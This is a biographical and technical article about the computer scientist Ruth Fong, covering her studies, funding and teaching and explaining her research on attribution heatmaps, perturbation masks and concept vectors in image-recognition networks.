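# Ruth Fong: her career and research on explaining neural networks, from Harvard and Oxford to Princeton

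## Her studies, funding and posts, 2011 to 2026

Ruth Fong is a computer scientist at Princeton University who works on explaining the behaviour of image-recognition networks. She has developed methods for finding which parts of a picture a network relies on and how it internally represents things such as dogs or sky, and has studied whether such explanations help the people who receive them. She took her bachelor's degree at Harvard and her master's and doctorate at Oxford, and has taught at Princeton since July 2021.

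Most of her research concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which engineers usually use for images. Each layer of a CNN contains small pattern detectors, which researchers call neurons, channels or filters. Every neuron scans the whole image, and the strength of its response at a given place is its activation. Neurons in the early layers respond to simple local patterns such as edges. Later layers combine those responses to detect larger things, and the last layer produces a score for each possible class, such as "golden retriever" or "flute". An algorithm creates the detectors during training by adjusting millions of numbers, called parameters, until the scores match the labels that people have given to a large set of images. The trained network is often accurate, but reading its parameters does not reveal why one class scored higher than another.

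Research on that problem is called interpretability, or explainable AI. Some researchers build models whose reasoning a person can read directly, which they call interpretable by design. Others explain a network after it has been trained, which is called post-hoc explanation. Fong has done both, but mostly post-hoc work. A typical post-hoc explanation is a heatmap that marks the image regions most responsible for a prediction. A heatmap can look convincing and still be wrong about how the network works, so researchers have to check it against what the network does.

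### Harvard and the brain-activity study

Fong learned to program in high school and regarded it as a hobby until she reached Harvard, where she chose computer science over molecular and cellular biology. Her research there drew on both subjects. She worked in the laboratory of David Cox, who held a joint appointment in the two, and with Walter Scheirer, a computer-vision researcher. She later named both men among the mentors who first interested her in research. She also taught on three undergraduate computing courses and spent summers interning at Apple, Microsoft and the investment firm D. E. Shaw, according to *Ruth C. Fong '15 named Rhodes Scholar* (2014), an announcement by Harvard's School of Engineering and Applied Sciences.

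In her senior thesis of April 2015, Fong examined whether recordings of brain activity could serve as extra training data for an image classifier. The thesis grew into a journal article, *Using human brain activity to guide machine learning* (Fong, Scheirer and Cox, 2018). According to the contribution statement in the preprint (Fong, Scheirer and Cox, 2017), she carried out the experiments and prepared the figures.

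The brain data came from an earlier experiment in Jack Gallant's laboratory at Berkeley. A volunteer looked at 1,386 colour photographs of natural scenes while a scanner recorded his brain activity by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and processing reduced the recording to one response strength per voxel for each photograph. Fong and her co-authors used 1,427 voxels from seven regions of the visual cortex that process the content of a scene more than its edges and colours. Among these regions, the extrastriate body area responds especially to body parts, the fusiform face area to faces and the parahippocampal place area to places.

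They first trained a classifier on the voxels alone. From the brain's response to a photograph, it estimated the probability that the photograph showed, for instance, an animal. They used this probability as the photograph's "activity weight". They calculated weights only for the 646 photographs with a single clear subject and gave all others a weight of zero.

Fong and her co-authors then used the weights to train a separate classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), whose input was a description of the image. An SVM learns by minimising a penalty. The usual penalty, the hinge loss, is max(0, 1 − z), where z is the classifier's score for an image, positive if it points to the right answer and negative if it points to the wrong one. The penalty is zero for a confidently correct answer and grows the further off a wrong answer is. Fong and her co-authors multiplied it by 1 + c, where c is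 the activity weight. If z is −0.5, an activity weight of 0.9 raises the penalty from 1.5 to 2.85, so training gives more priority to classifying that photograph correctly. Once trained, the classifier used only the image, without any brain data.

The experiment covered four categories (humans, animals, buildings and foods) and two ways of describing an image to the SVM. One was the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), a handcrafted summary of edge directions that was standard before CNNs took over in 2012. The other was the output of a CNN trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In all eight combinations, the brain-weighted classifier was significantly more accurate than the ordinary one (p < 0.01, over 20 trials each). The gain was large with HOG and much smaller with CNN features.

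The size of the improvement is harder to determine because the journal article presents the accuracies in charts. Fong reports in the abstract of her undergraduate thesis, *Leveraging Human Brain Activity to Improve Object Classification* (2015), that the method halved the gap in accuracy between HOG-based and CNN-based classifiers. Morgan's *Brain training*, a trade-press article on the preprint, puts the improvement for a basic classifier at between 10% and 30% across the categories, without specifying whether these are percentage points or relative gains. Fong's figure is the better one to rely on because she ran the experiment, although it describes the thesis version of the work.

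There is good evidence that the weights carried real information from the brain. The team repeated the experiment for all 127 possible combinations of seven brain regions. Of the 64 combinations that include the body area, 63 gave above-average accuracy at recognising humans from HOG features. An arbitrary reweighting of the training images would not be expected to favour the body area for pictures of people. The place area had a significant effect for buildings and foods.

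The meaning of a high weight is less certain. In the preprint, Fong and her two co-authors took a strong brain response as a sign that the photograph was easy to recognise, and Morgan's article repeats that interpretation. In the journal version, they allow that a high weight may only mean that the response resembled the brain's typical response to that category, and they note that testing the "easy to recognise" interpretation would require data on how well people recognise the photographs. The study also used broad categories and data from only one of the four volunteers whom the Berkeley laboratory scanned. The method reduces more than a thousand voxels to a single number per photograph, and it needs new brain recordings for each new kind of task. Fong and her colleagues remark that the small gain with CNN features suggests CNNs may already capture some of the information in the weights.

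### The Rhodes Scholarship and the Oxford doctorate

In November 2014 Fong won a Rhodes Scholarship, which pays for two or three years of study at Oxford. She was one of 32 Americans selected from 877 nominees. In an interview for the *Harvard Independent* soon afterwards, she said she hoped to become a professor, do research in biologically inspired machine learning, and teach and encourage "all kinds of people" to enter science and engineering. Much of the interview concerned women in computing. Fong argued that schools should teach computer science before children settle on what they might become, and that the field needed room for "bad and mediocre female programmers", since it already had room for mediocre men. She thought women who feel they must succeed on behalf of all women are more likely to leave.

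The Rhodes Trust's entry, *Ruth Fong*, lists her under St John's College and 2015, the year she took up her Rhodes Scholarship at Oxford. She finished a master's in neuroscience in 2016, although Harvard SEAS had announced that she would take two master's degrees, one in mathematics and the foundations of computer science and one in computer science. She then began a doctorate in engineering science under Andrea Vedaldi in the Visual Geometry Group, Oxford's computer-vision laboratory.

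Fong submitted her thesis, *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, in the autumn term of 2020. Her examiners were Andrew Zisserman of Oxford and Antonio Torralba of MIT, both prominent in computer vision. In the introduction, she gives practical reasons for explaining models. Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on a well-curated dataset, but accuracy does not explain a decision. After a misdiagnosis or a self-driving car crash, people need an explanation and, if possible, a fix. They also need to know that a model is not basing its decisions on race or gender. As an example of such bias, Fong cites early machine translation, in which researchers found that the learned representation of "doctor" was closer to male pronouns.

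She organises the thesis around a comparison with medicine. The attribution methods that Fong developed with Vedaldi are based on blurring part of a picture and watching the network's prediction, much as a doctor pricks the skin with an allergen and watches for a reaction. She compares her work on how groups of neurons represent a concept to molecular imaging, and interactive visualisations to the stethoscope, because they let a developer explore the inside of a network quickly and with little preparation.

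During her doctorate, Fong spent a summer each at Google Research in Zürich and Facebook AI Research (FAIR) in London. She calls both stays internships, but according to a footnote in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019), she did the work for that paper "as a contractor at FAIR". The internship at Facebook and the contract work may well have been the same stay. The paper lists her affiliation as Oxford and that of Vedaldi, her supervisor, as Facebook. The collaboration also produced TorchRay, a public software library for attribution.

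### The Open Philanthropy fellowship and the report on verifiable claims

In May 2018 Fong became one of the first AI Fellows of Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The fellowship paid for doctoral study. According to *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, the funder chose seven machine-learning researchers from more than 180 applicants and recommended about $1,245,000 for the whole class over five years. The University of Oxford's *DPhil student Ruth Fong selected as AI Fellow* gives a lower total, about $1.1 million. The funder called its figure an estimate because future tuition costs and exchange rates were uncertain, which may explain the difference. Neither organisation published Fong's share.

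Open Philanthropy made the grant under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. It thought AI might eventually change civilisation as much as the agricultural or industrial revolutions had. It considered a large improvement in human well-being the most likely outcome, but also saw significant risks. It looked for academically excellent applicants who had technical knowledge, reasoned carefully and wanted to make the long-term, large-scale effects of AI a central focus of their research.

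In her own statement, which Oxford published with the news, Fong said that scientific advances have often outpaced people's ability "to ethically use new technology". She described her research as part of a wider effort to make AI interpretable to humans, which she said was needed "to understand failure cases, such as AI reflecting human biases". She also hoped to reduce the risks of AI by encouraging diversity among those who develop and deploy it. She reasoned that people are more likely to notice preventable harms if more communities take part, from basic research through to commercial products. She had expressed a similar concern to the *Harvard Independent* four years earlier, but by 2018 she had added an argument about safety to the one about fairness to women.

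These positions are compatible, because a method that exposes a biased decision might also expose a more dangerous fault, which gives a funder worried about large-scale risk a reason to pay for it. But Fong's statement does not mention catastrophe or human extinction, so it is not evidence that she shared the funder's views. Fellows could decide for themselves which research was most valuable, and their topics varied widely. Fong's class included Noam Brown, who had built the poker program Libratus, and Jon Gauthier, who was modelling how people acquire language.

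In April 2020, Fong and 58 co-authors published a policy report, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). They observed that AI companies had adopted ethical principles that nobody outside could check. Airline passengers, they pointed out, trust the technologies, laws and institutions behind a manufacturer rather than its publicity about safety. The report therefore deals with "verifiable claims", which they defined as falsifiable statements on which evidence and argument can bear. Its ten recommendations include a task force to work out how to conduct and fund third-party audits, as an alternative to companies' self-assessment, and support for interpretability research, with a focus on risk assessment and auditing.

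Fong is tenth in an author list that runs roughly in order of contribution, which suggests she played more than a token part. She did not necessarily endorse every recommendation, because according to a note on the first page, authorship implies full endorsement only for the five lead authors. The paper's definition of a verifiable claim closely fits her own research. In her thesis she treats an explanation as a prediction of how a model will behave on certain inputs, which an experiment can refute. The thesis also shows a small sign of interest in outside oversight. In a table that matches medicine with AI, she lists the British and American medicines agencies as regulators for medicine and puts "TBD" for AI.

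### Teaching at Princeton

Schwarz (2022), in a profile for Princeton's computer science department, reports that Fong looked specifically for teaching jobs after her doctorate. Fong joined the department in July 2021. Her post follows a model the department calls "teaching + x", in which the teaching load is low enough to leave time for another academic interest. Fong's "x" is research on explaining AI models and on bias in image datasets, much of it with her Princeton colleague Olga Russakovsky. Princeton University's staff page, *Ruth Fong*, lists her as a lecturer, while she describes herself as a teaching professor; both titles refer to the same post on the teaching faculty.

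Her best-known contribution to the curriculum is in COS 126, the introductory computing course. About half of all Princeton undergraduates take it, some 300 in an average semester. Fong and her co-instructors added a final project in which students decide what to build. She had come to programming through a similar project at Harvard, where she wrote a phone app for ordering takeout meals from the dining hall as her final project in an introductory course. She told Schwarz that students should "feel ownership over their work and knowledge", and that one of the most gratifying moments in teaching comes when a student has learned enough from a project to become the teacher. The course administrator, Kobi Kaplan, called the project a great success.

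In April 2025 Fong received one of the engineering school's Excellence in Teaching Awards for teaching COS 126 in autumn 2024. In Princeton Engineering's *Teaching awards honor excellence within and beyond the classroom*, Christal Chen, a first-year student whom Fong also advised, called Fong's precept (a small discussion class) one of the most interactive she had attended. Chen said Fong took care that the students got to know one another.

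Fong also teaches COS 324, an introduction to machine learning. Khan, Mahinpei and colleagues (2026) studied how students in the course use generative AI in *Characterizing the Relationship Between Generative AI, Student Behavior, and Learning Outcomes*. They gave the class CubBot, a large language model chatbot with an interface made for the course. Fong is the last of the five authors. Anha Khan, the first, presented the work as a poster in February 2026 in the student research competition of SIGCSE, a conference on computing education. The course had 134 students according to the published abstract and 136 according to the conference programme's entry for the poster (2026).

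Earlier research had dealt mostly with beginners' programming courses, where a chatbot can write the code that students are supposed to learn to write. COS 324 focuses more on understanding mathematical and algorithmic ideas. The researchers analysed anonymised chat logs to see what students asked for. They also ran a randomised test comparing students who could use CubBot during an assessment with students who could not. The logs alone cannot show whether the chatbot helps, because a student who is lost may ask more questions than one who is doing well.

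The findings appear in *Adventures with CubBot*, an April 2026 Princeton senior thesis on the project. Students used the chatbot mainly to clarify concepts and work out how to apply them. Those who used it more did not necessarily perform better academically. The randomised test involved only some of the participants, half of whom kept access to CubBot while answering conceptual problems. The abstract does not report how the two halves' scores compared.

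## Finding the parts of an image that drive a decision

Throughout her doctorate, Fong worked on the attribution problem, which is to find the regions of an image responsible for a network's decision, such as labeling a photograph "flute". When she began, researchers already had several ways of drawing a heatmap over an image. Fong and Vedaldi objected that most of these heatmaps had no definite meaning, because it was unclear what observation could show that a highlighted patch was unimportant.

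### Explanations as predictions

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, call an explanation a meta-predictor, a rule that predicts the responses of another predictor. For a network that detects robins, one possible rule is that it answers "yes" exactly when the picture shows a robin. Another is that rotating the picture doesn't change its answer. Neither rule will hold perfectly, but a researcher can measure how faithful each explanation is by checking how often it fails across many pictures.

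A good explanation also has to be simple and informative. Someone who knows that the network is a robin detector learns nothing new from the rule about robins. A rule that covers rotations of up to 30 degrees is more informative than one that stops at 5 degrees, but it is also more likely to be wrong.

Fong later summarized this position on a conference tutorial slide: "An explanation should be falsifiable" (Fong, 2020, in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks*). Leavitt and Morcos (2020) reached a similar view separately. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, they argue that the field relies too much on intuition built from individual examples, and that this has sometimes led to illusory progress.

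Applied to a heatmap, the idea predicts that blurring the marked region will make the network's score for "flute" drop sharply, which anyone who can run the network can check.

### Meaningful perturbation

Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 method, meaningful perturbation, searches for the region of an image where as little blurring as possible sharply lowers the network's score for a class. It represents the region as a mask, a grid of numbers between 0 and 1 that controls how much to blur each pixel.

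The sources disagree about which end of the scale means "blur". In the quantity that the 2017 method minimises, 1 leaves a pixel alone and 0 blurs it fully. In the introduction to her thesis, Fong uses the opposite convention. The 2017 paper is not even consistent with itself, because its printed formula for the blur also treats 1 as full blur. With 1 for "keep" and 0 for "blur", the algorithm looks for the mask m that minimises

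f(blurred image) + λ₁ Σ(1 − m) + λ₂ Σ|∇m|³

The first term is the network's score for the class in question, here "flute". The second adds up the amount of blurring over all pixels, so it penalises a large blurred region. The third depends on how sharply the mask changes from one pixel to the next, so it penalises a ragged mask. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of these two penalties.

The search starts with a blurred disc in the centre of the picture. At each of 300 steps, the algorithm calculates how a small change in each mask value would alter the total, then adjusts the values slightly to lower it. In the flute example, the finished mask blurs only part of the photograph, yet the score for "flute" falls from 0.9973 to 0.0007.

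An invented example shows why the size penalty is necessary. Suppose a picture of a dog has only 100 pixels, and the dog's face takes up 10 of them. Suppose also that λ₁ is 0.01 and there is no penalty for raggedness.

| What the mask blurs | Score for "dog" | Size penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| The face (10 pixels) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| The whole picture (100 pixels) | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

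If only the score counted, the best mask would blur everything, which wouldn't show where the dog is. With the penalty included, blurring only the face gives a much lower total than blurring everything, but this depends on λ₁. If λ₁ is 0.0001, the total is 0.02 for blurring the whole picture and 0.051 for blurring the face, so blurring everything is better. If λ₁ is 0.1, the total for the face rises to 1.05, and the best choice is to blur nothing.

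The penalty for raggedness is there because neural networks are sensitive to certain unnatural patterns, which an unrestricted search will find. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's trials, the mask formed fine swirls along the rim of a cup, and the network stopped recognising the cup. In another, the mask added sharp artefacts to the sky but did not delete the pole, as it was supposed to. To discourage such masks, Fong and Vedaldi penalised abrupt changes, learned the mask on a coarse grid of 28 by 28 cells, and randomly shifted the image by a few pixels during the search so that the mask could not depend on exact positions.

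The masks sometimes covered unexpected objects. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi then blurred each object by hand and found that the spoon affected the score more than the jar did. They suggest that ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars, which seemed to be true of the ones they looked at.

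They also used blurring to test an existing method, contrastive excitation backprop, which had highlighted the back bumper of a truck. Blurring a box around the bumper raised the truck's score from 0.717 to 0.850, so the bumper was not supporting the prediction. Blurring a box based on their own mask greatly reduced the score. This is a single picture that they chose themselves, but they also ran a larger comparison, in which their method needed the smallest boxes on average to suppress the score by 80%, 90%, 95% or 99%. That comparison somewhat favours their method, because it is optimised to suppress the score with a small region.

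Researchers can also use masks to test general hypotheses. Fong and Vedaldi had noticed that animals' faces seemed to matter more than their feet, so they compared the mask values at eyes and feet in 3,558 photographs from 76 classes of animal. In every class, the eyes mattered more on average. The difference was large for tigers and slight for bison.

### Extremal perturbations and TorchRay

Two years later, Fong and colleagues criticised the 2017 method for the weakness that the dog example shows. A class score, an area and a measure of smoothness are different kinds of quantity, so there is no natural way to weigh them against each other. Different weights produce different masks, and it is unclear which is right.

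Fong developed their replacement, extremal perturbations, with Mandela Patrick and Vedaldi. The user chooses an area in advance, say 5% of the picture. The algorithm then finds the mask of that size that gives the highest class score when the region inside it stays clear and everything else is blurred. A mask value of 1 again means "keep".

To hold the area fixed, the algorithm sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and penalizes any deviation from the list that a perfect mask would give. For a 5% mask, that list is 95% zeros followed by 5% ones. This penalty also has a weight, but Fong and her co-authors make it as large as the computer's arithmetic allows, so the penalty works as a fixed limit rather than something to trade against the score.

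The algorithm builds a smooth mask from a coarse grid. Each cell of the grid spreads into a soft-edged disc, and each pixel takes the highest value among the discs that reach it. Fong and her colleagues prove that such a mask can never change more abruptly than the edge of a disc. Because the mask's size and smoothness are fixed beforehand, the algorithm only has to optimise the mask's effect on the network.

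In an example with a mousetrap, Fong and her colleagues calculated masks for 5%, 10% and 20% of the picture. The network still predicts "mousetrap" with high confidence from each. The smallest mask picks out the coil as the most important part, and the larger ones add other regions in decreasing order of importance. In other pictures, the 5% mask selects a banjo's fretboard and an elephant's tusk.

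A researcher can try masks of several areas to find the smallest one that gives at least the same score as the whole picture. Fong and her co-authors call this mask extremal and conclude that no smaller mask would reach that score. This holds only for masks that are smooth by their definition, and only if the search has found the best mask of each size, which a step-by-step search cannot guarantee for a neural network. They also checked whether the score always rose as they showed the network more of the picture, up to the extremal area, and it did for 98.45% of the images in ImageNet's validation set.

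The same procedure works on the neurons inside a network. It keeps a fixed number of neurons in one layer and switches off the rest, instead of blurring pixels. In one example, 25 of a layer's 528 neurons were enough to maintain the class score. The procedure does not show what those neurons detect, which Fong studied separately using concept vectors.

For a numerical comparison, the 2019 team used the pointing game, which counts how often the hottest point of a heatmap falls on the object that the class names. They tested two networks, VGG16 and ResNet-50, on two collections of photographs, PASCAL VOC and COCO. These were the accuracies in 2019, in per cent:

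| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Gradient | 76.3 | 72.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 79.9 | 90.7 | 49.7 | 58.5 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |

RISE, another perturbation method, hides random parts of the picture many times and combines the results. Extremal perturbations ranked first in one of the four columns of results, second in another and third in the other two. That was a clear advance on meaningful perturbation, which had scored 37.5% on COCO with a third network, GoogLeNet, compared with 51.0% for the best method.

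The team produced these figures with TorchRay, a library they released with Facebook AI Research. It runs on PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks, and contains both attribution methods and benchmarks for comparing them. Fong and Vedaldi describe it as "research oriented" and supply code that reproduces results from several papers. In her thesis, Fong explains that difficulty reproducing other people's methods and measurements had held the field back. Similar packages existed, but their developers had focused more on generating heatmaps than on benchmarking.

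### The case for gradients

Most of the competing methods in the table send a signal backwards through the network, from the class score to the image or an intermediate layer. The simplest is the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed by a tiny amount. The gradient has a precise mathematical meaning and needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. The paper *NormGrad* (2019) reports that perturbation masks need several hundred such passes, and describes an alternative that needs at most four. That is fast enough for a developer to produce heatmaps while the network is still training.

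Fong accepts that the gradient has a clear meaning, but not that this makes it a faithful explanation of a particular decision. She and Vedaldi give the example of a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its gradient is the list of weights, so every photograph gets the same heatmap.

Nonlinear neural networks have a related problem called saturation. In an example from other researchers that Fong reproduces in her thesis, a network classifies a picture of a goldfinch as it gradually brightens from black. The network's score for "goldfinch" levels off at about a tenth of full brightness. Beyond that, the gradient is small, although the bird is still the reason for the prediction.

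Many researchers have altered the rules for sending the signal backwards to get cleaner pictures. Fong objects more strongly to these methods, because after passing through many layers under special rules, the signal no longer has an obvious meaning. Her tutorial slide on propagation methods reads "Fast, but difficult to interpret". Fong and her 2019 co-authors cite experiments that support her doubts, in which some of these methods produced the same heatmap whichever class they were explaining, or even after the experimenters changed the network's parameters.

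The two families overlap, since Fong's own algorithms use a gradient at every step to improve the mask. Her algorithms differ in that they accumulate information over hundreds of steps and produce a final edit whose effect anyone can measure.

Fong also worked on improving the faster methods. *There and Back Again* (2020), which she wrote with Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi, Xu Ji and Vedaldi, places several of them in a common framework and introduces a new one, NormGrad. Training changes a network's weights according to their gradients, and NormGrad marks the places in an image that contribute most to those gradients. It works at any layer, whereas Grad-CAM, which combines a layer's activations according to their gradients, fails at all but the last convolutional layer. This let the team combine heatmaps from several depths to use both the fine detail that early layers preserve and the late layers'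 better ability to tell classes apart.

In a picture of a cat and a dog, the basic version of NormGrad highlights both animals even when used to explain the class "tiger cat". The cat raises the score for that class and the dog lowers it, but both affect the gradients. The four authors therefore proposed a more selective variant, and a procedure that can make any such method more sensitive to the chosen class. They also introduced a class-sensitivity test, which switches the class and checks whether the heatmap changes. A heatmap that stays the same cannot explain why the network chose one class over another.

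### Objections to perturbation, and how to judge a heatmap

A half-blurred photograph looks unlike anything in the training set, so its score may fall because the picture is odd, not because the object is missing. Fong and her co-authors concede in *There and Back Again* that perturbed images fall outside the domain on which the network trained. Her 2019 results may show this problem. Keeping about 15% of a porcupine photograph and blurring the rest gave a higher score than the intact photograph did. In her tutorial, Fong says that suppressing the background "may overdrive the network".

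In 2017, Fong and Vedaldi simplified masks they had learned with blur and used them to edit 5,000 images in three ways: with blur, with random noise and with a flat colour. The score dropped quickly in all three cases, which suggests that the location of the edit mattered more than its type. But all three kinds of edit look unnatural. Other researchers have since filled the hidden region with realistic content from a generative model. This makes the picture more plausible, but the explanation then depends partly on what the generative model produces.

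If a few swirls on a cup can destroy a prediction, that quirk is a fact about the network, and a method that rules out masks that exploit it leaves that fact out. Fong and Vedaldi agree that such artefacts are informative, but say that they want to describe the network "under normal operating conditions". This is a reasonable choice, but if a network did rely on fine texture scattered across the image, a smooth mask would be a poor way to show it. The 2019 method builds smoothness into the mask, which makes this restriction explicit but doesn't remove it.

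The pointing game measures whether a heatmap finds the object, which may not be what the network used. Fong's thesis gives an example from Google researchers, whose network had learned to associate dumbbells with the arms that lift them. A perfectly faithful heatmap for "dumbbell" might highlight an arm. That would count as a miss in the pointing game, while a less faithful heatmap that landed on the dumbbell would count as a hit. By this argument, the table of 2019 scores is weak evidence about faithfulness for every method in it, including Fong's.

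Fong prefers a measure called the deletion game. The evaluator removes regions in order of their importance on the heatmap and records how fast the network's accuracy falls. An arm would then count as important if removing it made the prediction worse. She notes that this measure has biases too, since it can favour very pixelated heatmaps and methods that themselves add or remove regions one at a time. It also requires unnatural edits, so the first objection still applies.

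Sanity checks are a more modest kind of test. One replaces the network's learned parameters with random numbers, and another retrains it on shuffled labels. A heatmap that stays the same in either case has little to do with what the network learned. A third adds a constant to every pixel in a way that does not affect the predictions, so the heatmap should not change. Fong puts her class-sensitivity test in the same group. She compares these checks to the unit tests programmers run on small pieces of software. Failing one exposes a defect, but passing them all does not prove that the explanation is right. Extremal perturbations pass the first check, at least in the examples the team shows, where the masks change markedly as the parameters become random.

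More recently, researchers have also asked whether heatmaps help the people who look at them. Thomas Fel defended a doctoral thesis on the subject in July 2024, with Fong among the examiners, and posted it online in February 2025. The thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), introduces an attribution method with formal guarantees and reports trials with users. Heatmaps were enough to reveal a bias in simple situations but did little to help people understand a model in complex ones. Fel considers two possible reasons. The networks may reason too differently from people, or heatmaps may convey too little because they show which parts of an image matter to a network but not what it detects there.

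## How many neurons it takes to represent a concept

In her thesis, Fong separates the question of how many neurons a network needs to encode a concept such as "dog" from the question of how many concepts a single neuron helps to encode. Neuroscientists have long debated the same issue in the brain. Some have proposed "grandmother cells", neurons that each fire at the sight of one particular person, while others think a large population of neurons encodes each concept together.

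The number of neurons a network uses for a concept does not determine whether those neurons also represent other concepts. A network could use fifty neurons only for "dog", or it could use the same fifty for "cat" and "horse" as well.

### Net2Vec

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) addressed both questions quantitatively. They first argued that a layer usually has far fewer neurons than there are concepts in complex scenes, so the network must represent at least some concepts with combinations of neurons.

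Their method starts with a trained network, whose parameters stay fixed. They show it images in which people have labelled a concept, and record the activations of every neuron in one layer. An algorithm then learns one weight per neuron, so that the weighted sum of the activations is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. The list of weights is the concept vector. To decide whether an image contains the concept, they average each neuron's activation over the whole image and calculate

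probability = σ(b + Σ wₖāₖ)

Here āₖ is the average activation of neuron k, wₖ is its weight and b is a constant that the algorithm also learns. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a layer has only three neurons, which respond to fur, muzzles and wheels. Suppose also that the algorithm has learned the weights 2, 3 and −4 for "dog", and that b is −1.5.

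| Photograph | Fur | Muzzle | Wheel | Weighted sum plus b | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Fur coat | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.33 |
| Car | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | −4.1 | 0.02 |

The fur neuron responds equally to the dog and the coat, so it cannot tell them apart, but the combination can.

A second version of the method outlines the concept within the image. At each location, a neuron counts as 1 if its activation is in the top 0.5% of all its activations, and as 0 otherwise. The method adds up the weights of the neurons that count as 1 and marks the location as part of the concept if σ of that sum is above one half.

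The labelled images came from BRODEN, a collection of more than 60,000 pictures. Fong and Vedaldi used 1,189 of its concepts, which range from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For 682 of these concepts, people had also marked the exact region of the image where the concept appears. Fong and Vedaldi ran most experiments on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with five convolutional layers. They repeated the comparison on two other designs, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, and on five versions of AlexNet trained without human labels.

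### What the combinations achieved

In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the learned combination of neurons matched or beat the best single neuron at classifying 88.1% of concepts and at outlining 75.7%. Most of the exceptions were concepts with very few training examples or very small objects. On average, the combination improved outlining two- to fourfold in networks trained on human labels and five- to sixfold in networks trained without them.

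Combinations were almost certain to have some advantage over single neurons, because a single neuron is just a combination in which every other weight is zero. With enough examples, a search over all 256 weights in that layer should do at least as well. The point at which extra neurons stop helping is more informative. To find it, Fong and Vedaldi kept only the neurons with the largest weights, trained a new combination on those, and repeated this with different numbers of neurons. Fong reports that performance levelled off at 8 of the 256 neurons for "person" and at 64 for "airplane". Agrawal, Girshick and Malik ran a similar test on fewer objects in 2014 and also found that most objects needed many neurons, while "person" needed only a few.

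These numbers also depend on the task. Outlining objects took about 16 neurons on average and outlining colours 128, while classification levelled off by about 50 for most categories. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023), which presents a later method for studying concepts, uses the 16-neuron version as one of its baselines.

Fong and Vedaldi also objected to the usual practice of showing what a neuron detects by displaying the images that activate it most, because those images can make the neuron look better than it is. When they used the best single neuron for "dog" to outline dogs across the whole collection, it missed the dog completely in many pictures, often because its activation never reached the detection threshold. The combination of neurons gave useful outlines even for most of its weaker examples.

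To study how concepts share neurons, they counted how many concepts each neuron was the best at outlining. About 15% of the neurons in AlexNet's first layer were the best for at least 20 concepts. This count exaggerates the sharing, because every concept has a best neuron, even if that neuron outlines it poorly, and the first layer has so few neurons that each would be the best for about 11 of the 682 concepts on average. A neuron in the last convolutional layer is clearer evidence of sharing. It responded to sheep, horses and cows, apparently because it detected the torso of a grazing animal.

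Researchers can also compare concept vectors, usually by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The nearest neighbours of "dog" were "cat" (0.81) and "horse" (0.73) when the vectors came from outlining, and "muzzle" and "paw" when they came from classification. In the best-known result, adding the vectors for "grass" and "blue" and subtracting "green" gives a vector whose nearest concept is "sky". Fong takes this as a sign that the network has a coherent understanding of how concepts relate.

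The evidence for that is weak. The cosine between the result and "sky" is only 0.17, an angle of about 80 degrees. Among 682 random directions in a space of 256 neurons, the closest to any given vector would typically have a cosine of about 0.19. Notably, the nearest concept was still a sensible one, but the paper gives only four such sums, and the authors chose them.

### Information the network may not use

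A concept vector shows that a layer contains enough information to detect a concept, but not that the network uses that information. The learning algorithm fits the vector's weights to labelled examples, so they can reflect any pattern that correlates with the labels, including one that later layers ignore. If dogs often appear on lawns, the vector for "dog" may give weight to a neuron for grass, even if the network does not use grass to recognise dogs.

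To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change the neurons and watch the output. Fong describes a dispute from 2018 over such experiments. Morcos and colleagues switched off neurons one at a time and found that those most selective for one class mattered no more to overall accuracy than the others, and sometimes less. Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment but measured each class separately, and found that switching off a neuron selective for a class reduced accuracy on that class. Averaging over all classes had made this damage hard to see.

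### The case for single neurons

The most systematic support for the single-neuron view came from network dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017 and Fong and Vedaldi built on for their own method. Network dissection marks the places where a neuron's activation is in its top 0.5% and measures how well they overlap with regions people have labelled. In a network that classifies scenes, one neuron responded to faces and another to staircase railings.

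The same group then tested whether individual neurons were special. They applied a random rotation to a layer's activations, which replaces each neuron with a mixture of all of them. The number of units that matched a concept fell significantly. A rotation destroys no information, so a weighted sum of all the units could classify "dog" equally well before and after. The fall therefore shows that training tends to line up concepts with single neurons, which the accuracy of a full concept vector cannot show.

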